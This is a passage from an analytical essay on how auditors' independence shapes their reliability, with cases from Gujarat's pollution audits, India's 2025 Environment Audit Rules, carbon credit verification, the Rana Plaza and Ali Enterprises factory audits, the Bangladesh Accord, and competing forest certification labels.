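Gujarat's regulator adopted at least part of the system. On 23 January 2015 it changed its rules so that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked, according to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. 3ie doesn't mention a central pool to pay auditors or pay tied to accuracy, so it is unclear whether the regulator adopted those too.

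The national government followed in August 2025 with the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which create a profession of registered auditors to supplement government inspections. Rule 13 requires a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. The rules also forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a project or to audit their own earlier work.

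However, the rules elsewhere allow auditors to work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), without explaining how this fits with rule 13. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes two routes, one in which pollution boards hire the auditors and one in which industries hire them to check their own compliance. The second route does little harm if companies use the audits only for internal advice, but if regulators accept them in place of randomly assigned audits, a company could avoid the main protection in the rules.

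The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they don't settle whether companies will pay auditors directly or whether the fee will cover proper measurements. They also don't require back-checks. Government officials can still inspect a plant. If an official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's report prevails, provided the official gives written reasons and a senior officer approves. This could correct a false pass, but it would also let a lenient official overrule a strict auditor.

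Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these is happening. The rules require a public register of auditors but not publication of their findings. An auditor who discloses confidential project information without authorisation commits professional misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that such gaps in transparency and the unclear division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

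The scheme has been slow to start. The environment ministry put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying, monitoring and disciplining auditors for five years from March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, which makes it an awkward choice to oversee audits of industrial polluters. In late May 2026 it still wasn't accepting applications from auditors, and its *Corrigendum* had told readers to disregard draft guidelines posted on its website by mistake.

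### Carbon credits

Developers of carbon credit projects still choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. A carbon credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it, for example by protecting a forest or distributing cleaner cookstoves. An auditor must approve the claim before a registry issues the credits, which the developer sells to companies that want to offset their emissions.

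In July 2025, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the EPA, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Science* that auditors hired in this way can't guarantee that credits are real. They examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest registry in the voluntary market. Earlier research or Verra itself had identified all of them as seriously overstating their benefits. According to their replies to critics, reprinted by REDD-Monitor in *Caveat emptor*, 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had worked on at least one of the projects, and together they had carried out 305 audits, about three per project.

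The best-known case is the Kariba forest project, which received up to 30 times the carbon credits it deserved. Four auditors approved it, and Giles writes in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy) that all four are still auditing.

Besides the auditor's fear of losing the developer's business, Giles and Coglianese point to an unconscious bias towards the client. In laboratory experiments, people who merely imagined working for one side of a deal interpreted the evidence in that side's favour. The Gujarat results fit both explanations, because auditors the plant neither chose nor paid had less to lose by being strict and perhaps felt less as if they worked for it.

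Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that Giles and Coglianese deliberately picked 95 bad projects out of 2,485. It says that four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with identified problems, and that some cases involved alleged fraud by developers. It also cites Verra's enforcement, including the suspension of four auditors involved in 37 rice-growing projects and the performance scores introduced in 2024. Giles and Coglianese reply that they never presented the sample as representative and wanted only to find out whether a few bad auditors were to blame.

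Neither side's count answers that question. If most auditors handle many projects, most will eventually approve a bad one, even if they are usually careful. And if four auditors review most of the projects, they will probably also make most of the mistakes. To answer the question, we would need to know how many sound projects each auditor had approved, and how often auditors approve inflated claims when the developer hasn't chosen them.

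Verra also defends payment by developers as normal practice in almost every regulated industry, and asks, "Who else would?" In the Gujarat experiment, a central pool funded by donors paid the auditors. A levy on developers could fund a similar pool without letting any of them choose an auditor. Verra's better argument is that carbon projects vary too much for a standard fee. A flat fee was practical in Gujarat partly because about nine in ten of the plants made textiles. But even without a standard fee, someone other than the developer could choose the auditor and negotiate the price.

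The registry, the obvious candidate, earns more when it issues more credits. Buyers do little to offset this incentive, because they also want plentiful, cheap credits. Gujarat at least had a regulator willing to punish heavy polluters and a court that had demanded the audits.

Back-checks would also be harder to use. A second team can count the cookstoves or measure the trees again, but it can't measure how much forest would have disappeared without the project, and many of the inflated claims come from estimates of that loss. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, says that their job is to check whether a project follows the registry's rules and that the registry is responsible for issuing credits. But according to Giles and Coglianese, Verra has told the public that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real.

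## Clothing factory audits before Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord after it

Auditors of clothing factories usually report to the factory's customers, whereas Gujarat's auditors worked under a court order and reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2018) says that Western brands adopted codes of conduct for their suppliers from the late 1990s, under pressure from journalists and the anti-sweatshop movement. A social audit checks a factory against such a code, which typically covers pay, working hours, child and forced labour, and health and safety.

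The brand usually decides which factories need an audit, and either the brand or the factory pays. The auditors visit for a day or a few days, walk through the building, read the payroll records and interview workers. Their report goes to the brand and the factory's managers, and workers and shoppers seldom see it. A factory can also seek certification under an independent standard and show the certificate to any buyer.

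### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions from the non-profit Social Accountability International. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) calls these conditions "clear violations of that very standard".

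RINA was under some supervision. The Express Tribune reported that it was one of 21 certifiers accredited by a body that Social Accountability International had set up, and that RINA had certified 100 companies in Pakistan.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, two months before the fire, but no longer did by the day of the fire. That could be true of the exits, since a manager can lock a door in seconds, but it is less convincing for barred windows. The victims' association and several unions and campaign groups later filed a complaint arguing that RINA should also have noticed child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems (summarised by OECD Watch). In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted arson, but workers need usable exits however a fire starts.

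The complaint amounts to an accusation that RINA was negligent and missed problems the standard required it to look for. Knowingly certifying a dangerous factory would have been fraud. Managers can also defraud an honest auditor by coaching workers or keeping a second set of records. Better training and more time can help a careless or deceived auditor but won't help much with a dishonest one.

### The audits at Rana Plaza

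The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,130 people and injuring about 2,500. The best evidence about its audits comes from a lawsuit in Ontario against the Canadian retailer Loblaw and its auditor, Bureau Veritas. Doorey describes the case in detail.

Rana Plaza stood on a former pond and lacked proper approvals from the start. Its designers intended it for shops and offices, and it was too weak for a clothing factory's generators and machinery. The owner still added storeys, and clothing factories moved in. One supplier, New Wave, employed about 1,600 people there, and about half its orders came from Loblaw.

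Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas for a "basic social audit", which cost $1,200. New Wave paid. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would have checked the construction and structural integrity of the building, but Loblaw chose the basic version. An auditor can do everything in such a contract carefully and honestly and still not examine the danger that kills people. (The scope of outside tests matters just as much for AI models.)

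Even so, the basic audits found warning signs. Bureau Veritas reported 21 violations in 2011 and nine more in 2012. In both years New Wave couldn't produce its factory licence, which the auditors placed in their second-highest risk category. In the 2011 report, the auditors noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of the illegal floors. According to *Vacuousness of CSR on Display in Loblaws' Victory* (Doorey, 2017), neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on any of the violations, and Loblaw increased its orders. The plaintiffs also said that WRAP, a certifier Doorey considers industry-friendly, had refused to certify New Wave's factories in 2012.

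An accurate audit report doesn't protect workers if the only reader with the power to act can ignore it. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman said that nothing in the audit reports had "suggested a problem". The reports didn't assess the building's structure, but Loblaw had read about a missing licence and illegally built upper floors, which gave it good reason to spend $2,000 on a structural assessment.

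Another audit at Rana Plaza is harder to classify. In June 2012 an Indian affiliate of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland audited a factory on one floor. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which helped bring a complaint about the audit, objects in *More for show than safety* that the audit report described the construction quality as good. TÜV Rheinland replies in *Bangladesh* (2018) that the structure was outside the audit's scope. If both are right, the auditors gave a favourable opinion on construction they hadn't examined. That is worse than not mentioning it, because a reader would take the opinion for a finding.

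### Which auditors report more violations

Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how reliable ordinary audits are. Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies and analysed 16,795 audits conducted from 2004 to 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories wouldn't distort the results. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent certain auditors to the worst factories.

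The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The number varied with who carried out the audit and who paid for it:

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
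| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 2% more |

Each difference is small, but if the effects multiply, as in the statistical model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers to the factory, paid by the buyer. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each extra year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

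Returning auditors may grow friendly with managers, or they may keep looking at the problems they found last time. Short and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They suggest several possible reasons for the effect of gender. One, from their interviews with auditors, is that most workers in these factories are women, who tend to speak more openly to other women.

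The payment effect looks small beside the results from Gujarat, where a reform that changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them eliminated about 80% of false passes. One likely reason is that buyers in this study nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid could not easily replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The two studies measure different things, but the comparison suggests that letting factories choose their auditors may bias audits more than having factories pay them.

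But there were no back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors should have found. A team that reports more violations may be more accurate or just more pedantic. Short and colleagues found that violations fell with each successive audit, and that auditors recorded 2.8 fewer at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The factories may have become safer, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for.

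Counting violations also gives very different problems equal weight. The company's health and safety checklist had seven items on emergency preparedness, five on fire safety and eight on toilets. A blocked exit counted as much as a lack of first-aid supplies, so a factory could score better than average and still be dangerous enough to kill its workers.

*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes and monitoring are more likely to accompany better working conditions. But a brand can adopt a code without creating any of those conditions, as Loblaw's conduct at Rana Plaza suggests.

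### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

Unions and campaign groups had designed much of the alternative before Rana Plaza collapsed. In 2010 they called on buyers to push for safety reviews of all multi-storey factories and for every safety audit to be public. By September 2012 two companies, the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, had signed an agreement based on these ideas, but it needed at least four more major buyers to take effect. Doorey recounts that no others joined, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed 112 workers that November.

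The death toll at Rana Plaza changed the brands' minds. Within weeks, unions and brands signed a revised version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Daily Star reports that more than 200 major brands, including H&M and Primark, promised to buy only from factories in the Accord's repair programme.

The Accord was a legally binding contract, unlike a code of conduct, which a brand writes for itself and can choose not to enforce. The brands paid for a shared inspectorate whose engineers checked fire, electrical and structural safety. The inspectorate published its findings for each factory, with a deadline for each repair. A factory that refused to make repairs would lose its orders from every brand in the agreement. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration. Workers also had a protected complaints system, which Textile Focus' *Inheritance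 to influence* lists among the Accord's core features.

This arrangement removed most of the reasons for a lenient report. The engineers had no fee to lose if they failed a factory, and the factory couldn't find an easier inspector because all the brands used the same one. Like random assignment in Gujarat, the Accord took the choice of auditor away from the factory. A brand that learned of a serious danger could also no longer ignore it and keep buying, a problem that better auditors alone could not have solved at Rana Plaza.

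Over a decade, the programme carried out about 56,000 inspections and resolved more than 140,000 safety problems at over 2,400 factories, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*. Each factory averaged about 23 inspections and 58 repairs, while an average social audit found 6.5 violations. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the programme's engineers used a different list of hazards and kept going back, but the difference gives some idea of how much a short visit with a general checklist can miss.

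These figures count repairs, not the injuries or deaths avoided. They also have no comparison group, and some of the factories might have improved anyway, because the government and a separate group of mostly North American retailers ran their own inspection programmes after 2013. Still, an engineer's follow-up check that a factory has replaced faulty wiring is better evidence of safety than a certificate, because it records a physical change.

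### The factory owners' objections

Factory owners objected to the cost of repairs. The brands paid for the inspections and promised commercial terms that would make repairs affordable, but the factories generally had to pay for sprinklers, fire doors and stronger columns themselves. Owners complained that the same brands kept bargaining for low prices. Their objection to how the Accord shared costs is fair, and the problem also affects safety, because an owner who can't afford a repair has a strong reason to delay it or hide the defect.

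The other main objection was about sovereignty. Owners and officials argued that inspecting factories was the Bangladeshi state's job, and that foreign brands and unions had no right to decide which businesses could survive. The brands could reply that they were only choosing their own suppliers. But when 200 large buyers drop a factory together, an owner who disputes the engineer's finding has few other customers, and Bangladeshi voters can't remove the people who made the decision.

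The state's record weakened this argument. A factory collapse in 2005 had killed 65 workers, and another in 2006 had killed 22. Both buildings lacked proper permits, as Rana Plaza later did. Officials ordered the evacuation of Rana Plaza when cracks appeared the day before it fell, but nobody enforced the order. The owner announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers called the workers back.

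### Manufacturers on the board

The owners' side won much of what it wanted. After a long legal battle, the Accord had to leave Bangladesh, and the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over its work on 1 June 2020. The RSC inherited the Accord's staff and operations, according to International Accord's *RSC*, and brands that belong to the Accord's successor agreement now meet their commitments in Bangladesh through it. The important change is that manufacturers now help supervise the inspectors, because they share control of the RSC with the brands and the unions.

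Labour groups say this partial control has made the RSC less effective. The manufacturers' association replies in Textile Focus' *BGMEA's observations on the concerns of Accord Witness Signatories about RSC's Functionality* that all three groups have an equal voice and that the RSC is committed to the Accord's level of transparency. With equal votes, the manufacturers could not outvote the other two groups. But board seats are a common route to capture, and a board can weaken inspections without changing any findings, for instance by extending deadlines or delaying publication. RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) describes the organisation's approach as "customer-centric", which is an odd aim for an inspectorate if the customers are the factories.

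There is some evidence that transparency has declined. In *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023), the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a think tank in Dhaka, criticised late data and irregular updates from board meetings.

The repair figures are harder to interpret. More than a decade after the collapse, only 665 of about 1,800 factories had fixed all the hazards from their initial inspections, according to The Financial Express's *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Industry leaders blamed staff shortages, slow follow-up inspections and the addition of boiler safety and other new findings to the list.

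The RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives more recent totals. By 30 June 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and verified the repair of 81%. The figure was 88% including repairs that factories had reported but inspectors hadn't yet checked. Roughly 30,000 hazards, or 17 per factory, still lacked a verified repair. The repair rate was the same for hazards found in initial inspections as for those found later, although factories have generally had longer to fix the initial ones.

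An inspectorate that only wanted to please factory owners would probably have approved more repairs by now. Inspectors also found 60,413 hazards after the initial inspections, which suggests that they kept looking, though some of these findings may date from before the handover. But slow verification can suit an owner who would rather not pay for a repair, as long as orders keep coming. Better evidence would be how often factories lose orders for missing deadlines, and whether this has become rarer since 2020.

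Repair rates are also hard to compare over time because the Accord's steering committee changed how it calculates them, starting with the reports for 2026. But the new reports show separate results for the fire, electrical, structural and boiler repairs most likely to save lives. This is better than a single total, in which a missing sign can count as much as a weak column.

Mirdha reports in *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety* that the RSC has decided to also monitor wages, employment contracts, discrimination and the freedom to join a union. Manufacturers' influence could matter more here than in safety inspections, where a second engineer can measure a column again. Checking whether workers feel free to organise depends on what they are willing to tell an inspector, and their employers' representatives help run the inspectorate.

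### Whether auditors are liable to workers

Victims of both disasters tried to hold the auditors responsible, with little success. In the Ontario case, survivors and relatives sought about C$2 billion from Loblaw and sued Bureau Veritas for negligence. Justice Paul Perell dismissed the case in 2017 before it reached trial. He held that Bangladeshi law applied and that most of the claims had missed its one-year deadline. He also considered the case under Ontario law, and accepted that Bureau Veritas could have foreseen harm to the workers, but found its relationship with them too distant to create a legal duty.

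The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Das v. George Weston Limited* (2018). Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* explains that Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the structure, and that no precedent made a service provider liable to outsiders for failing to do work beyond its contract. The court accepted that an auditor might owe workers some duty, but only within the scope of the work it had agreed to do. Later citations of the decision show that the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

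The ruling gives auditors a reason to promise as little as possible, though it seems fair not to blame an auditor for skipping a check that nobody ordered. If Loblaw had paid the extra $2,000 and Bureau Veritas had inspected the columns badly, the workers would have had a stronger claim than they had when nobody inspected the columns. But if auditors were fully liable, a firm that earns $1,200 from an audit couldn't easily insure itself against a claim of C$2 billion and might stop auditing the most dangerous factories.

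The cost of losing may also discourage other victims from suing. In 2017 Perell ordered the plaintiffs to pay C$1.35 million towards Loblaw's legal costs and nearly C$1 million towards Bureau Veritas's. A Delaware court dismissed a similar case against Walmart, J.C. Penney and The Children's Place, which were buyers, not auditors.

Victims can also complain to a national contact point, an office that a government sets up to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It can mediate and make recommendations but can't order a company to pay compensation. The complaint about TÜV Rheinland went to the German contact point in 2016. According to the OECD, mediation failed because the two sides disagreed too deeply about social audits. The contact point then issued a statement suggesting that they discuss whether buyers rather than factory owners should pay for audits, and whether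 audits should cover building safety. TÜV Rheinland announced that the statement had exonerated it.

Ali Enterprises might have been a better test of an auditor's liability, because fire safety was within the scope of SA8000. The complaint against RINA went to the Italian National Contact Point in 2018. After two meetings in 2019, the complainants signed a settlement, but RINA refused to. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, the agreement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits. The contact point's final statement, in December 2020, recommended a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability". An Italian trade union confederation had also asked the contact point to publish the conciliator's report, but it remains confidential because RINA did not agree, according to the Italian National Contact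 Point's *Italy* (2020).

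## Forest labels with rival standards

The Bangladesh Accord could hold every factory to the same safety rules because all its brands shared an inspectorate. But a timber company that finds one forest label's rules too strict can apply for another. New York's garages compete by applying a fixed standard leniently, whereas forest labels can compete by writing looser standards, so a label can be lax even if every auditor applies its rules honestly.

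Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on a binding convention to protect forests. This failure led many environmental groups to turn to labels, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and the UN agency FAO lists forest companies as co-founders. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade association, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year or two later. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) explains that SFI gave companies more flexibility than FSC did.

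European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body that endorses national schemes, including SFI. The rivalry was bitter, and in 2005 environmental groups ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* calling SFI "a historic greenwashing effort".

### Who writes the rules and who pays

The schemes differ mainly in who controls the standard:

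| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental groups, with some forest companies | US forest industry association | European forest owners |
| Who controls the standard | Environmental, social and economic members, with a third of the votes each | At first the industry association, since 2007 a separate non-profit with a three-part board | National bodies write their own standards, which PEFC checks against its requirements |
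| Who supervises certifiers | A specialist accreditation body that FSC set up | National accreditation bodies | National accreditation bodies |
| Who pays the certifier | The forest company | The forest company | The forest company |

Timber companies can't change FSC's rules without support from environmental or social members. SFI's board now looks formally similar, but the industry wrote the original standard that later boards started from.

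FSC's ten principles cover working conditions, indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value, as well as logging. A certificate lasts five years, with an audit every year. SFI's early standard resembled FSC's in places but suited industrial forestry better. Under all three schemes, the company chooses and pays an approved certifier, so FSC's voting rules do not address the issuer-pays conflict.

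### Whether rivals drag standards down

Fischer and Lyon model a market with an environmental group's label and an industry label. A label requires a certain amount of environmental improvement, s, and buyers pay a price p(s) that rises with it, though less and less steeply. Companies differ in θ, what each unit of improvement costs them. With only one label available, a company joins if

p(s) − θ × s > p(0)

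where p(0) is the price of an unlabelled product. A stricter label gets more out of each member but has fewer members. The environmental group chooses the standard that produces the most total improvement, and the industry association chooses the one that produces the most profit.

In their main example, costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and the price is the natural logarithm of 1 + s. Multiplying each label's requirement by its share of companies gives the total improvement:

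| Labels on offer | Improvement required | Share of companies | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental label only | 9.0 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label only | 2.2 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.0 (environmental), 1.5 (industry) | 8.4% (environmental), 42.3% (industry) | 1.40 |

When the industry label is introduced, a company with a cost of 0.2 switches to it from the environmental label and makes 7.5 fewer units of improvement. The environmental label earns the company 2.30 and costs it 1.80, for a profit of 0.50, while the industry label earns it only 0.93 but costs 0.31, for a profit of 0.62. About 7% of companies switch this way. Another 35%, which had no label before, join the industry label and make 1.5 units of improvement each, which exactly offsets the loss from the companies that switched.

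They cancel only because costs are spread evenly. When Fischer and Lyon simulated other cost patterns, the industry always set a looser standard than it would have set without a rival. The environmental group sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes loosened it, and whenever it loosened it, total improvement fell. Competition did the most harm where companies had similar costs, because the two labels were competing for the same members. The model assumes that buyers understand both labels perfectly and auditors make no mistakes, so competition can harm the environment even when nobody is deceived.

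Fischer and Lyon leave campaigning out of their model, but they acknowledge that an environmental group could reduce demand for the industry's label by attacking it. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that something like this had happened, and that public comparisons to FSC had pushed its rivals to raise their standards.

*Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* compares how the written rules of FSC and SFI changed in the United States. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's rules did so by more, which widened the gap between them. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's might benefit them. A count of new rules would therefore overstate how far SFI had moved towards FSC.

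This is evidence against a race to the bottom in the written rules, at least in the United States. It doesn't refute Fischer and Lyon, whose comparison is with the standard that the industry would have set if FSC had never existed, which nobody can observe. (Without FSC, the industry might not have set one at all.)

The case that FSC loosened its own standard is weaker, since its American rules became stricter. FSC does let manufacturers mix certified wood with certain kinds of uncertified wood, so its logo on a product can mean less than its certificate for a forest. That is a concession to manufacturers, but FSC could have made it only because certified wood was scarce. Auditors can also enforce rules less even as the written rules become stricter.

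Companies have mostly chosen the labels that industry or landowners started. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) reports that PEFC's certified area grew from 262 million hectares in 2013 to 300 million in 2023. FSC's fell slightly, mainly because FSC suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. In North America, PEFC schemes covered 164 million hectares and FSC 60 million.

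### What certification does to forests

Certified forests often look better than others because well-run forests need the fewest changes to qualify. A study therefore needs to compare them with uncertified forests that are about as well managed as the certified ones would have been without the certificate.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, compared 64 FSC-certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones from 2001 to 2012. They also followed each forest over time to control for lasting differences between forests, such as a more skilled manager. They found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation in the years just before certification, during the first five-year certificate or during later renewals.

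The estimate is imprecise, though. In the matched comparison, certification was associated with 0.03 percentage points more clearing a year, with a margin of error of about 0.06 points either way. The average forest lost 0.11% a year, so certification could have reduced clearing by about a quarter without the study detecting it. The satellite data also couldn't show whether loggers had damaged forest that was still standing. *Evaluation of forest cover loss in properties in the Sierra Madre* compared 42 properties in northern Mexico and found no significant difference in forest loss between certified and uncertified ones, either before certification or in the nine years after.

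The results may have been weak partly because certification required little change. Early efforts in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed. Blackman and his co-authors cite their earlier analysis of 35 Mexican forests, in which most of the more than 1,000 corrections that auditors demanded concerned minor procedural matters. But they also cite a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, in which most corrections required substantive changes in practice.

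*Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 525 logging concessions, 34 of which obtained FSC certificates, and finds no significant effect of certification on forest loss. The paper points out that a standard changes nothing if the companies that adopt it already meet it. Peruvian concessions in general were far from meeting it, since government inspectors found that about 60% of the timber they checked was illegal. But the 34 certified concessions may have been among the few that already obeyed the law.

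Results from Brazil are more favourable. *Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) used data from 2001 to 2019 to match small plots of certified forest in two Amazon states with plots in other forests set aside for sustainable logging. Certified plots were less likely to lose their forest, although the result held better in some regions than in others. In the Amazon, logging often opens the way for farmers who clear the land illegally, and a company under annual audit has more reason to keep them out.

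The largest differences are in wildlife. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, set up cameras at 474 locations in seven FSC concessions and seven similar uncertified ones nearby, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. From 1.3 million photos, they estimated that cameras in the FSC concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often as cameras in the uncertified ones. The ratio was 2.7 for mammals over 100 kilograms, and there was no difference for those under 10 kilograms. Hunters prefer large animals, and the researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions.

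FSC companies there close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers, so certification could plausibly reduce hunting. However, Zwerts and colleagues didn't measure the concessions before certification, so the companies that applied may already have controlled hunting. One FSC company also refused to let them in, and a company with few animals would have had the most reason to refuse.

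Comparisons between whole countries are less useful, because national totals include land that no certifier visits, which could hide even a large improvement in certified forests. Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that countries with more certified forest lost less forest between 2013 and 2023, but SA Forestry's *New study confirms FSC certification contributes to maintaining and increasing forest cover* (2025) reports a study that found a benefit, especially in lower-middle-income countries.

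### Why an honest label can reveal so little

A forest label usually shows a shopper only that the product passed. *Coarse Grades* gives a similar example from US household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the exact figure.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows that a certifier without rivals can do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose, for example, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. The certifier can inspect sellers at no cost and commits in advance to a fee and a rule for what it will publish.

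The certifier charges 50, certifies everyone who pays, and publishes only who is certified. If every seller pays, certified products have an average quality of 50, so buyers pay 50 for them. Buyers assume that an uncertified seller is the worst possible and pay it nothing. A seller that pays the fee is left with 50 − 50 = 0, the same as if it refuses, so it might as well pay. (At a fee of 49, every seller would be better off paying.) The certifier collects the entire value of the market, and buyers learn nothing about any product.

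Publishing each seller's exact quality would earn the certifier much less. A seller with a quality of 30 would never pay 50 to reveal it. The certifier's best fee would be 25, and only sellers with a quality above 50 would pay it. The rest would sell without a certificate for 25, their average quality. With half the sellers paying 25, revenue would average 12.5 per seller instead of 50.

Sellers pay for the empty certificate because buyers would assume the worst about them without it. If buyers assumed that an uncertified seller was average, nobody would pay. The timber market is far from Lizzeri's extreme case, because only about a tenth of the world's forests are certified and buyers have little reason to assume the worst about the rest. But an import law or a retailer that treats uncertified timber as suspect moves the market toward that case. Rico-Straffon and colleagues mention American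 and European rules that require importers to verify where timber comes from. Under such pressure, a company has reason to buy any certificate that its customers accept, however little it reveals.

The result also assumes that sellers can't change their quality. If they can, certifying everyone gives no seller a reason to improve, and buyers will pay less for certified products. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier does raise quality in this case, but not to the level that sellers would choose if buyers were fully informed.

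Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can instead lead to full disclosure. For example, if a second certifier offers to publish exact quality for a fee of 5, a seller with a quality of 90, left with nothing by the first certifier, can now keep 85. When the best sellers leave, the average quality of those still with the first certifier falls below 50, so its certificate is no longer worth the fee. The next-best sellers then leave too, and so on down the scale.

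Good sellers in Lizzeri's model want buyers to know how good they are, unlike New York's motorists, who only wanted a pass. The model's buyers know exactly what each certifier's announcement means, whereas few shoppers know what FSC or PEFC requires. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) show in *Label Confusion* that even a little uncertainty about a label's standard can reduce or eliminate its value. They call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's refusal to join any club that would accept him as a member. A shopper who sees a label on a product from a company with a poor reputation may conclude that the label is easy to get, which makes it worth less to companies that deserve it.

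### Hidden rejections and lower tiers

When sellers can earn one of several grades rather than a single pass mark, the value of a lower grade depends on whether buyers can see who failed to get the higher one. In *Fear of rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) study sellers who can apply to a strict certifier and, if rejected, try an easier one. Academic journals, for example, seldom say which papers they rejected, and a rejected paper often appears later in a less selective journal.

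Suppose that 100 timber companies hold the easier of two labels. Sixty applied for it directly and have an average quality of 60. The other forty had first failed to get the stricter label and have an average quality of 40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay 52, the average across all 100. The sixty that applied directly lose 8 on average because buyers suspect that they failed too. This stigma makes the stricter label more attractive, and Farhi and colleagues find that a certifier can increase its market power by keeping rejections secret.

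Forcing certifiers to publish rejections would therefore help sellers, but Farhi and colleagues find that it would leave buyers less informed about quality. This is probably because a public rejection hurts a company more than a secret one, so companies unsure of passing would go straight to the easier label and the strict certifier would examine fewer of them. Compulsory publication of credit ratings could have the same effect. The effect should be smaller where a rule requires companies to apply to the strict certifier, because they then can't avoid rejection by not applying.

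### How FSC disciplines its certifiers

Accreditation is meant to protect an honest standard from lenient certifiers. Assurance Services International (ASI), the body that accredits FSC's certifiers, sends staff to watch their audits and makes unannounced visits to the companies they have certified. ASI requires certifiers to correct any faults it finds and can suspend those that don't.

ASI suspended the certifier BM TRADA on 10 February 2020, according to FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM TRADA* (2020). While watching a chain-of-custody audit in 2019, ASI found that BM TRADA had missed violations at one of its clients. Chain of custody is the tracking of certified wood from the forest through each manufacturer and trader. ASI suspended BM TRADA because it decided the certifier hadn't done enough to correct the problem. The suspension was to last at most six months, but ASI extended it to October,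 then lifted it on 14 September.

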